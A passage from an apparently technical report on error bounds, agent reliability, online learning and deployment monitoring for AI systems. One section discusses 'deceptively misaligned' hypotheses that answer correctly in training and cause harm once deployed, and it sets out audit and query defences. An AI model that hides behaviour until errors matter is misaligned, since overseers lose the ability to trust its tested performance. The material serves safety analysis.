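Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or they may benefit from no longer having their earlier reasoning in their context. Removing the history also reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason before answering.

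### Half-lives and task-length curves

For realistic tasks, most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that compares AI agents' success with the time people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that agents have a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute of that working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

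Under this model, the horizon for 80% success is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter k describes how the hazard changes over a task. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is lower. The estimates of k were about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted this result and withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard.

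The shape matters most when a task requires high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon is about nine minutes with a constant hazard and about 30 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long.

The error rate per step can fall over a long task even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half the tasks have a 2% chance of error at each step and the other half have none, so the average starts at 1%. Among tasks still free of errors after 100 steps, 88% are from the easy half, so the error rate at the next step is about 0.2%, even though no task has become safer. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote in 2025.

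Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever METR's curve has a slope below 1, falling, constant and rising hazards within tasks can all produce exactly the same curve. More data of this kind therefore can't show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises.

Repeated runs of the same task help separate differences between tasks from changes in the hazard within a task. If every task is either always or never solved, two runs both succeed as often as one does. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, the chance that both runs succeed is the square of the chance that one does. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to make this separation. When the analysis compared only runs from different batches, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older data and three of five in the newer data. When it used all pairs of runs but only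 tasks that people had actually timed, the newer data supported a rising hazard for none of ten models.

The data have other weaknesses. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that last eight hours or more. In a later post on modelling choices, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the error in the 80% horizons at a factor of ten.

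### The same steps inside a longer task

Reading any of these curves as a record of what happens within a task also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there. When the task continued to step 48, it got the same 24 steps right in 573 of 800. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task continued to step 96.

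Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. In this experiment, predicting success on long tasks from the error rate on short ones would therefore give too high an estimate, even before the model had made an error.

Errors also became more frequent within a run. If the second 24 steps had been no harder than the first, the chance of getting all 48 right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. On average, it was about 50 percentage points below that square. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, error rates returned to the level of a short task. A company could split long tasks in the same way if it can verify the intermediate results. The experiment covers two small models and one artificial task, so the effect may be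 much larger or smaller for agents doing real work.

### Errors and recovery in agents at work

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labelled individual steps in agents' runs. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Independent errors at a single rate can't produce such a difference, but error rates that vary between tasks can. If 12% of tasks had a 40% error rate at every step and the rest had none, the software figures would look the same without any error causing another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* remains the better evidence on whether one error causes another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews many of these measurements, calls it the closest to an intervention.

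Clustered errors should leave more tasks free of errors than independence predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found this pattern when it joined short API tasks into chains. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the segments when each was run alone, which would give 35% success on chains of 20 if failures were independent, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. The paper attributes the rest to correlation, because a model that handles the early segments of a chain tends to handle the later ones.

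Agents often fail to recover from a mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, AI judges found that in 69.5% of runs with a first mistake, the agent never recovered to solve the task, and that in 38.5% its reasoning never mentioned the error. Yet in software engineering, about 60% of the steps right after a wrong one were correct. A correct next step is therefore a poor sign of recovery, since an agent can write correct code based on a wrong assumption.

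Recovering from only some errors may not help much. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may make both recovery and completion more likely, so recovery may not explain the whole difference of about 40 points.

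*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a three-state model to show how much recovery could matter. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error. A run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good and a probability r per step of returning to clean. The table gives the results after 100 steps.

| Recovery rate r per step | Runs that have not failed | Runs that end clean |
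|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 20% | 59% | 53% |
| 50% | 77% | 73% |

The error rate on clean histories is 3% in every row, so a company that measured only this rate couldn't tell a 5% success rate from a 73% one.

The 2026 measurements suggest that errors cluster within runs and that recovery is the exception. They don't support a single correction to the formula that assumes independent errors. That formula tends to underestimate success when its error rate is averaged over tasks of mixed difficulty, and to overestimate it when the rate comes from short, clean tasks.

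### What to measure

The safest figure is the success rate on whole tasks as long as those the model will do when the company deploys it. As with whole conversations, the bound for one fixed model then applies even though the steps within a task are dependent, but the sample size is the number of independent tasks. A log of 10,000 steps from 100 tasks therefore has a Hoeffding margin of 12 percentage points, instead of the 1.2 points that 10,000 independent steps would give.

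To learn why tasks fail, the company should record the error rate on histories with no errors separately from the rate after an earlier error. Comparing the two within the same task removes some of the effect of difficulty. Inserting errors into otherwise identical histories, as Sinha and colleagues did, removes more. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint in short and long versions of the same task, which would show whether a rate measured on short tasks also holds for long ones.

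*ReflectPO* (2026) measures recovery in two ways, as the share of wrong steps that the agent later corrects and as the share of runs with errors in which it corrects all of them. For the small model Qwen3-8B, these were 18.7% and 14.2%. Partial recovery helped little in *When to Intervene?*, so the share of fully corrected runs is probably the better guide to whole-task success. The company should count a correction only if it repairs both the wrong step and its consequences.

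## Guarantees that assume no probability model of the inputs

Every guarantee so far has relied on a probability model of the data, even if the model only limited how fast dependence fades or how far the distribution moves. None of these models fits the orders placed by someone who keeps probing a fraud filter to find what gets past it. Online learning theory covers such cases because it allows inputs to arrive in any order and allows an adversary who knows the learner's method to choose them.

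### Mistake bounds and regret

In each round of online learning, the learner receives an input, predicts its label, sees the correct label and may then change its model. A mistake bound limits the total number of wrong predictions for any sequence of inputs of any length. The bound holds only if some model in the class gets every label right.

Suppose the company has 1,000 candidate classifiers and knows that one of them never errs. It predicts by majority vote among the candidates that have made no mistake yet. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong and are removed. Ten mistakes would leave less than one candidate, but the one that never errs always remains, so the vote makes at most nine mistakes, however the cases are chosen.

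If no candidate is perfect, the usual measure is regret, which is the learner's total number of mistakes minus that of the best candidate in hindsight. The learner now has to predict at random, because an adversary who can foresee its answer can make every answer wrong. A standard method gives each of the M candidates a weight of 1, multiplies the weight by exp(−η) after each of that candidate's mistakes, and follows a candidate drawn in proportion to the weights. The proof compares two limits on the total weight after T rounds:

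1. The total is at least the best candidate's weight, exp(−η × its mistakes).
2. By Hoeffding's lemma, each round multiplies the total by at most exp(−η × the learner's chance of a mistake + η²/8), starting from M.

Combining them and choosing the best η gives

expected regret ≤ √( T ln M / 2 )

Here Hoeffding's lemma applies to the learner's random choice instead of the data, so the proof needs no assumption about the inputs. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 186 mistakes, or 1.9 percentage points. The margin for the best of 1,000 classifiers on IID data was 2.2 percentage points, and the two formulas differ only in δ.

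Dropping every assumption about the inputs therefore barely increases the margin, but it changes what the guarantee covers. The guarantee compares the learner with the best candidate on cases that have already occurred, so if every candidate errs half the time, the learner may too. It also requires that the learner receive the correct label after every prediction. It doesn't cover the company's fixed classifier, which could get all of its next 10,000 cases wrong. The earlier online-to-batch proofs had to assume something about the data to turn regret into a limit on risk.

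### One cut-off on a line

For an infinite class, ln M is infinite, and whether learning is possible can depend on the assumption about the inputs. Suppose the correct label is "yes" when a score between 0 and 1 reaches an unknown cut-off, and "no" otherwise. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs, because a single score can be labelled "yes" or "no", but no cut-off labels the lower of two scores "yes" and the higher "no".

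Suppose the learner answers "yes" only to scores at least as high as the lowest score so far whose correct answer was "yes". It then errs only when a new score's correct answer is "yes" and the score is lower than all earlier ones with that answer. If the scores are IID, the lowest such score after t rounds is equally likely to have arrived in any of them, so the chance of a mistake in round t is at most 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds up to fewer than ten expected mistakes.

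An adversary can force a mistake in every round. It presents 0.5 and declares the learner's answer wrong. If the correct label is "yes", the cut-off is at most 0.5, and the adversary presents 0.25 next. If it is "no", the adversary presents 0.75. Each label halves the interval that can contain the cut-off, so even after 10,000 mistakes some cut-off still fits every label. A learner that predicts at random still errs at least half the time on average, because the adversary can choose the label the learner is less likely to predict.

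The Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988, measures how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. Its definition uses a tree in which every node holds an input and has one branch for "yes" and one for "no". A class of models shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some model in the class gives all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. The adversary forces one mistake per level of this tree by always taking the branch that the learner did not predict.

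If the Littlestone dimension is a finite number d, a learner can also make at most d mistakes. It splits the remaining models by the label they give the next input and predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new input would make a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore leaves a group with a smaller dimension.

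Dawid and Tewari (2020), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, use the class of cut-offs to show how far the VC and Littlestone dimensions can differ. This class has VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension, so it is easy to learn from IID data but impossible to learn against an adversary.

Part of this contrast comes from treating the score as infinitely precise. If a computer stores the score in 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion distinguishable cut-offs, and the majority vote makes at most 32 mistakes. But the same counting argument for linear rules over 1,000 such scores gives a limit of about 32 million mistakes, so rounding helps only with very simple classes.

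### Adversaries with limited precision

To keep forcing mistakes, the adversary has to place each score more precisely than the last. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) studies an adversary that lacks this precision. In each round the adversary picks a distribution, possibly in response to earlier rounds, and the input is drawn at random from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under the uniform distribution. At σ = 1 the inputs are uniform, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary regains full control of them. The adversary may still choose the labels freely.

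With σ = 0.01, the adversary can confine the scores to as little as 1% of the range. After 20 halvings, the interval that can contain the cut-off covers about a millionth of the range, so the next score falls inside it with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The learner already knows the label of any score outside the interval.

Haghtalab and colleagues proved that, for any class of VC dimension d, some algorithm has an expected regret of order

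√( T d ln(T/(dσ)) ) + d ln(T/(dσ))

up to logarithmic factors, and that for some classes no algorithm can do much better. The VC dimension therefore determines the rate again, as it does for IID data. For cut-offs, 10,000 rounds and σ = 0.01, the first term is 3.7 points per case, ignoring constants. An adversary 10,000 times as precise would raise it only to 4.8 points.

The proof is difficult because the adversary adapts. If the adversary fixed all its distributions in advance, the inputs would be independent and a ghost sample would work. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) explains that this approach fails against an adaptive adversary because swapping real and ghost inputs in the first t rounds can lead to 2ᵗ different next inputs, which is too many to control using the VC dimension.

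Haghtalab and colleagues instead include the adversary's inputs in a larger set of independent points. One way to do this is to draw k uniform points for each input and accept each point with a probability proportional to the adversary's density there. The first accepted point then has exactly the distribution the adversary chose. At σ = 0.01, the chance of rejecting 1,400 points in a row is below one in a million. Drawing 1,400 points for each of 10,000 inputs gives 14 million independent uniform points, which include all the adversary's inputs with more than 99% probability. When they do, any small region that contains few of the uniform points also contains few of the adversary's inputs.

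Smoothness is a reasonable assumption when measurement noise blurs every input, but it is harder to justify when a person can set an input exactly, for example by typing an amount into an order form.

### Which random processes allow learning

Assuming that the data are random doesn't by itself restore learnability. Dawid and Tewari proved that a class is learnable under every random process, with any kind of dependence, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. For a learner that predicts one case at a time, it is easy to see why the dimension must be finite. A fixed sequence is a random process that always produces the same data, so a guarantee for every process has to cover every sequence.

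They proved the same for a learner that sees the whole log first. They measure its expected loss at each step given the past, averaged over the steps, as the token bounds for language models do. If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, there is a process on which the learner does worse than the best model in the class by at least 1/8, however long the log. If the dimension is finite, choosing the model with the fewest errors on the log is enough, and the excess loss shrinks as √(dimension/n). When the data come from one component of a mixture, this measure soon covers only that component, so the company couldn't have used it to foresee problems in a regime that its log never visited.

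*Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) studies which input processes let the average error approach zero when the correct rule could be anything. Suppose each case carries a product code, and any code may have either label. The company receives one case about product 1, then two about product 2, three about product 3, and so on, so its first 10,000 cases involve 141 products. A learner that sees the labels can memorise them and err at most once per product. Its error rate is then at most 1.4% over those cases and at most 0.14% over the first million. A model that stays fixed after training can misclassify every case about later products, because their codes did not appear in its training data.

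Hanneke proved that a fixed model can learn if and only if, for every sequence of input sets that shrinks to the empty set, the share of time the process spends in those sets falls to zero. Every stationary process meets this condition, but the product example doesn't. In *Universal Online Learning*, Blanchard (2022) proved that a weaker condition is necessary and sufficient for learners that keep receiving labels. For every division of the inputs into countably many regions, the number of regions visited must grow more slowly than the number of cases. Blanchard also found a single rule that works whenever any rule does. It copies the label of the most similar past case, but deletes a past case after using it twice. Without that limit, a few misleading cases could cause any number of wrong predictions.

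*A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) shows that every process has some learner that succeeds on it, but that no single learner succeeds on all processes. An adversary that knows the learner can prepare a sequence that defeats it, even though another learner, designed for that sequence, would have succeeded.

These theorems give no rate, so the company can't use them to compute a margin for 10,000 cases. It also can't use its log to check whether their condition holds. Hanneke proved that, if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no test can reliably determine whether a process allows learning, even with unlimited data.

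### Traps

The results so far also require a limit on the loss from a single mistake. Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022) proved in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* that if the loss can be arbitrarily large and the rule can be anything, learning is possible only when the process produces finitely many distinct inputs, in which case memorising them is enough.

For a system that acts, bounding the reward per step doesn't guarantee low average regret, because one action may lead into a trap that ruins every later step. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and a button either doubles its income permanently or ends it permanently. The agent can't tell which without pressing the button. If it presses after a fraction u of the T steps, it falls short of the best policy by uT in the first case and by (1 − u)T in the second. One of these shortfalls is at least T/2, so the worst-case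 average regret is at least 1/2 per step, however long the agent runs.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most regret guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that mistakes are recoverable, either because actions have no lasting effect or because the environment resets after every episode. The sample sizes given earlier for learning a policy by trial and error rely on such resets.

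They also argue that shrinking the average regret is the wrong goal when a single error can be catastrophic. A learner with 100 excess mistakes in 10,000 rounds has an average regret of 1%, but any of those mistakes could be catastrophic. They therefore measure performance by the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of the per-round probabilities, and require the total regret to approach zero.

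The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but on some problems, any agent that asks in only a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The analysis therefore also assumes local generalisation: the extra risk from copying the mentor's action for a similar input is at most proportional to the distance between the two inputs. Under this assumption, both total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero as the horizon grows, provided that the class of possible mentor policies has finite Littlestone dimension, or has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. Regret here compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent with low regret can still be careless if the mentor is. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that total regret approaches zero as the planned horizon gets longer, not as a given run proceeds.

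Without a mentor, an agent might still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) presents a cautious algorithm whose average regret vanishes even though one action can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The guarantee holds only for a fixed input distribution, so it does not cover inputs that an adversary chooses.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the general problem as open. Its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, calls for an algorithm whose average regret vanishes even if the environment contains traps and lies outside the learner's class of hypotheses. The button example implies that such a bound is possible only if the agent is compared with a benchmark weaker than the best policy or receives outside information. The mentor provides both, but the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues has to know a class that contains the mentor's policy, so it doesn't meet the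 agenda's condition about environments outside the learner's class.

AISI also notes that continued training during deployment gives only an average-case bound, under which "single errors could still occur". The 186 extra mistakes allowed in the example with 1,000 candidates could all occur in the most harmful cases.

### Is the Littlestone dimension too hard to compute?

In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that mistake bounds can't make a language model's safety predictable. They treat the safe responses to a forbidden request as a class, whose Littlestone dimension determines how many mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case. Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in 2017, under an assumption about computation, that no fast algorithm can approximate this dimension closely, even when the whole class is written out as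 a table. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can predict the number of mistakes before the response appears. They consider this partly good for safety, because attackers can't predict it either.

The assumption was the randomised exponential time hypothesis, under which certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that the ordinary version of this hypothesis is false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The randomised version is therefore false too, because randomised algorithms can do anything ordinary ones can. The 2017 theorem is still correct as a conditional statement, but because its assumption is false, it is no longer evidence that the dimension is hard to approximate. The refutation doesn't provide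 a fast way to approximate the dimension, and Spelda and Stritecky also cite a later hardness result by Manurangsi.

Even if approximation is hard, the conclusion doesn't follow. A hardness result concerns the worst case. The proof constructs classes that are difficult, and a language model's safe responses may not form such a class. A mistake bound also doesn't require the exact dimension, since the limit of nine mistakes came from counting candidates. A company can estimate how often a fixed model responds unsafely by testing it on independent requests, and the bound for one fixed model doesn't contain the Littlestone dimension. Spelda and Stritecky's demonstration consists of a few prompts about one question, which is weak evidence that real models are unpredictable.

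### Hypotheses that wait until errors matter

Another objection is that, even if the guarantees hold without the IID assumption, a model could still cause harm in deployment. Wrong answers usually do no harm during training but can in deployment, so a learned hypothesis that can distinguish training from deployment could answer correctly until an error would cause harm. AISI calls a model "deceptively misaligned" if it appears aligned in training and pursues harmful goals once deployed.

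A bound on total loss can still allow large errors on the predictions that matter most. Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that no computer can run, is an example. It averages the predictions of all computer programs, giving a program of b bits a weight of about 2⁻ᵇ. On any sequence, its total logarithmic loss exceeds that program's by at most b ln 2 nats. This bound assumes no fixed distribution, so a distribution shift cannot invalidate it. But if the correct program has 1,000 bits, the bound allows an excess of 693 nats, which is enough for 50 predictions that each give the correct outcome a probability of one in a million.

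Giving shorter hypotheses more weight is a partial defence. Suppose the hypothesis that waits is the honest one plus a switch that takes 20 extra bits. Its weight is then about a millionth of the honest one's, and the ratio stays the same for as long as both predict equally well. When they disagree, the average would follow the honest hypothesis. This works only if hypotheses that wait are longer than honest ones. Neural network training also doesn't weight programs by length.

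A better defence is for the company to act only when all remaining candidates agree, and otherwise ask for the correct label. If one of the 1,000 candidates is always right, the company never errs, because that candidate is always among those that agree. Each question eliminates at least one candidate, so the company asks at most 999 questions, compared with at most nine mistakes under the majority vote. The method fails if no candidate is always right, and nobody can list all the hypotheses consistent with a neural network's training data.

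For a model already in use, the company can check a random sample of the real cases the model has answered. The model can't treat the sampled cases differently, because the company draws them only after the model has answered. Hoeffding's bound for sampling without replacement applies whatever process or adversary produced the cases, because the randomness comes from the draw. With 500 checked cases, the margin is 5.5 percentage points. The bound covers the average over that batch, not the next one, and the check comes too late to prevent an error with irreversible consequences.

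## Reporting the results to someone who must decide on deployment

Suppose the company will deploy its classifier only if the error rate stays below 5%. If the cases are IID, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.2%, so the classifier passes. But whoever approves deployment also needs to know the IID assumption's breakdown value, which is how far the cases can depart from IID before the bound reaches 5%.

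The idea comes from econometrics, where Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski defined a breakdown point of this kind in 1995. In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017), Masten and Poirier extended it to several assumptions at once. They start from the conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that still support it.

### One assumption at a time

The threshold leaves room for 3 points above the observed 2%, and the IID margin takes up 1.22 of them. Dependence multiplies that margin, so for a Markov chain the guarantee holds as long as

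1.22 × √( (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) ) ≤ 3

The fraction can therefore be at most 6.0, so λ can be at most (6.0 − 1)/(6.0 + 1) = 0.71. At that value, the average run of errors is between three and four errors long.

To allow for a shift in the data, we add the total variation distance to the upper limit on the error rate. That limit is 3.22%, so the distance can be at most 1.78 points before the total exceeds 5%. The classifier errs on 21% of unusual cases and 1% of the others, so each extra point in the share of unusual cases adds 0.2 points to the error rate. Their share can therefore rise by 1.78/0.2, or 8.9 points, from 5% to about 14%. This treats the two error rates as known. If we instead use the upper limits calculated from the log, 27.1% for unusual cases and 2.4% for the others, the share can rise only to about 11%.

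Reusing the test set also has a breakdown value. If the company picks the best of M classifiers fixed in advance, the limit reaches 5% when M is about 3.3 million. If the developer sees each exact score before building the next model, the limit is already 5.3% for the third model.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a breakdown value for any loss. A system's stability at threshold y is

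the smallest KL(Q‖P) among all distributions Q with an expected loss of at least y

Raising the error rate of the company's classifier from 2% to 5% takes a divergence of 0.016 nats. Starting from the 3.2% limit, it takes only 0.0043 nats, and a shift that makes every error about 1.6 times as likely is enough. Namkoong and colleagues argue that people find it easier to name an unacceptable error rate than to guess how far the data will move. They also trained two classifiers on health-care data from 2015. The two were almost equally accurate that year but differed widely in later years, so accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to stability.

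Some measures of distribution shift ignore inputs that the original distribution could never produce. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that covers both corrupted data and changes in the mix of cases.

A breakdown value depends on the proof as well as the system. The exact-rate inequality for Markov chains raises the breakdown value of λ from 0.71 to about 0.96, and the kl inequality raises the tolerated shift from 1.8 to 2.6 points. The company has no guarantee beyond the breakdown value, but the error rate may still be well below 5%.

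### Dependence and shift together

Dependence and shift use up the same 3 points, so the company can't rely on both breakdown values at once. The tolerated shift, in points, is

3 − 1.22 × √( (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) )

| λ | Error limit without shift | Tolerated shift (points) | Tolerated share of unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 1.3 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 0.9 | 9% |
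| 0.6 | 4.4% | 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 4.9% | 0.1 | 5.4% |

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the shift is 1 point. With λ alone the limit would be 4.4%, and with the shift alone it would be 4.2%. Both are below 5%, but together they raise the limit to 5.4%.

Masten and Poirier call the boundary between the safe and unsafe combinations a breakdown frontier. Its shape shows the trade-off between the assumptions (*Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes*, 2025). Here, raising λ from 0 to 0.3 reduces the tolerated shift by 0.4 points, and raising λ further to 0.6 reduces it by another 0.8.

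Uncertainty about λ also uses up part of the 3 points. With 98 runs of errors in its log, the company could show only that λ is at most 0.58. This raised its limit to 4.6%, which left 0.4 points for shift instead of 1.8.

### The assumption report

The report should begin with the quantity it bounds. For the log with 98 runs, the company could write: "The long-run error rate of this version of the classifier, on cases like those in the log, is at most 4.6%. The method gives a limit that is too low for at most about 5% of logs." The report should then list each assumption with its breakdown value when the others hold.

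| Assumption | Evidence | Breakdown value | Signal of failure | Action due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company fixed the classifier before the test | Record of every test run | A second model built after seeing the exact score | Another test run on the same cases | Test on new cases |
| Errors form a chain that forgets quickly | 98 runs among 200 errors, so λ ≤ 0.58 | λ = 0.66 | Runs of errors average more than three cases | Recompute the limit from a longer log |
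| Unusual cases stay near 5% | 500 of the 10,000 logged cases | 6.9% | Their share rises above 6.9% | Send the excess to human reviewers |
| Error rates on each kind of case stay the same | None before deployment | 0.4 points on the overall rate | Errors in a labelled sample of current cases | Stop automatic decisions and retest |

The first breakdown value is lower than before because dependence has already used up most of the margin. The 6.9% again depends on treating the 20-point difference between the two error rates as known. The last two rows share the same remaining margin of 0.4 points, so a rise in unusual cases to 6% would halve the margin for the last row.

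The last row deserves the most attention because it has the least evidence and little room for error. The report should state this next to the 4.6%, since a reader who sees only the limit would assume the company had checked everything it depends on.

### Monitoring signals and what to do about them

A change in the inputs doesn't always make a model less accurate, so the most useful alarm is based on errors. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas, computes a lower confidence limit on the deployed model's error rate that is valid however often anyone checks it. The method raises an alarm when this limit shows that the model has become significantly worse than it was before deployment. It needs correct labels, though they may arrive late.

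A betting test, like those used for exchangeability, shows how long detection takes. A gambler starts with a capital of 1, multiplies it by 0.08/0.05 after each error and by 0.92/0.95 after each correct case, and raises an alarm when it reaches 20. If the chance of an error never exceeds 5%, whatever the earlier outcomes, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

- If the error rate jumps to 8%, the alarm typically comes after about 370 labelled cases.
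- If it rises only to 6%, even a gambler who bets on exactly that rate needs about 3,000.

Clustered errors can set off this alarm even when the long-run error rate hasn't changed, because at λ = 0.5 an error has a 51% chance of being followed immediately by another. Labelling only every hundredth case avoids this, but collecting 370 labels then takes 37,000 cases. At an error rate of 8%, the classifier would get about 3,000 of them wrong before the alarm.

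The choice of average also affects how quickly a monitor detects a rise in errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the average risk over all steps since monitoring began. After 10,000 cases at a 2% error rate, the rate would have to stay at 8% for another 10,000 cases before the average reached 5%. The company should therefore restart its test regularly. Each restart adds a chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5%, monthly restarts could produce an average of 0.6 false alarms a year.

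When the risk in use exceeds the risk before deployment, *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) suggests that the model may have to go offline for retraining. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) runs a separate test for each candidate decision threshold, so a company could sometimes switch to a stricter threshold that has not yet failed its test instead of taking the model offline.

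If labels arrive too late, the company has to estimate the error rate from the inputs and the model's outputs. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), these estimates can be inaccurate when two sources of shift occur together and the estimate accounts for only one. The paper also estimates how much performance each possible repair would recover, which helps engineers decide what to fix first.

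### From an error rate to a number of failures

The expected number of failures is the error rate times the volume of use. At a million cases a year, the observed 2% means 20,000 failures, the 4.6% limit means 46,000 and the 5% threshold means 50,000. A manager who accepts an error rate "below 5%" may not accept up to 50,000 failures a year.

Dependence between cases doesn't change the expected number of failures, but here it makes the daily count vary more. On a day with 1,000 cases and a 2% error rate, the company should expect 20 failures. The standard deviation is about 4 if cases are independent, 8 at λ = 0.5 and 19 at λ = 0.9. A team that could correct 30 errors a day would rarely fall behind if cases were independent, but often would at λ = 0.9.

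The average error rate also doesn't measure how severe the errors are. Suppose 1 error in 1,000 costs €10 million and the rest cost €10 each. The 20 severe errors a year would then cost €200 million, and the other 19,980 would cost about €200,000. The test report would be identical for a second classifier with the same error rate but no severe errors.

The company could bound the average cost per case instead, but Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range of the loss. If losses can reach €10 million, the margin from 10,000 cases is about €120,000 per case, while the true average cost is about €200.

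Counting severe errors separately gives a more useful figure. If 10,000 independent test cases contain no severe errors, the severe error rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That still allows up to 300 severe errors in a million cases. Showing with the same confidence that a million cases would produce fewer than one on average would take about 3 million independent test cases with no severe errors.

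An attacker makes the average even less informative, because normally rare inputs become more common when someone looks for them. AISI states that safety arguments based on average-case behaviour don't give high assurance in this situation. In its agenda, AISI asks for bounds that connect an attacker's influence to the severity of the resulting failure, from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a hundredfold overdose, and says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

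### Do bounds track real performance?

Researchers have mostly tested whether quantities taken from bounds, called generalisation measures, predict which of two trained models has the larger gap between training and test error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison, covering more than 40 measures and over 10,000 convolutional networks. Some measures looked promising and others failed badly.

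Averages over so many networks can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and looked at the worst case for each. Every measure got the direction of the effect completely wrong for some change in the training set-up. Most reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, but none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth.

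More recently, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that small changes in training can greatly change a measure without affecting the model's accuracy much. They trained the same image network with different optimisers and learning rates. The path norm, a measure of the size of the weights, went from about 100,000 to about 0.1 and back, while the test error barely changed. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure varied less but gave almost the same value for an easy dataset as for a hard one. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on the chance that random weights fit the training data, was informative and ranked three datasets correctly by difficulty. However, this bound doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it can't be used to compare training methods.

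These comparisons used test data from the training distribution. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested measures on corrupted images and found that a measure's success on clean images didn't reliably carry over to corrupted ones. They also used each measure to choose a model and scored the choice from 0 to 1. A score of 0 meant the chosen model had the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data of any available model, and 1 meant it had the largest.

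| Basis for choosing | Average score (lower is better) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
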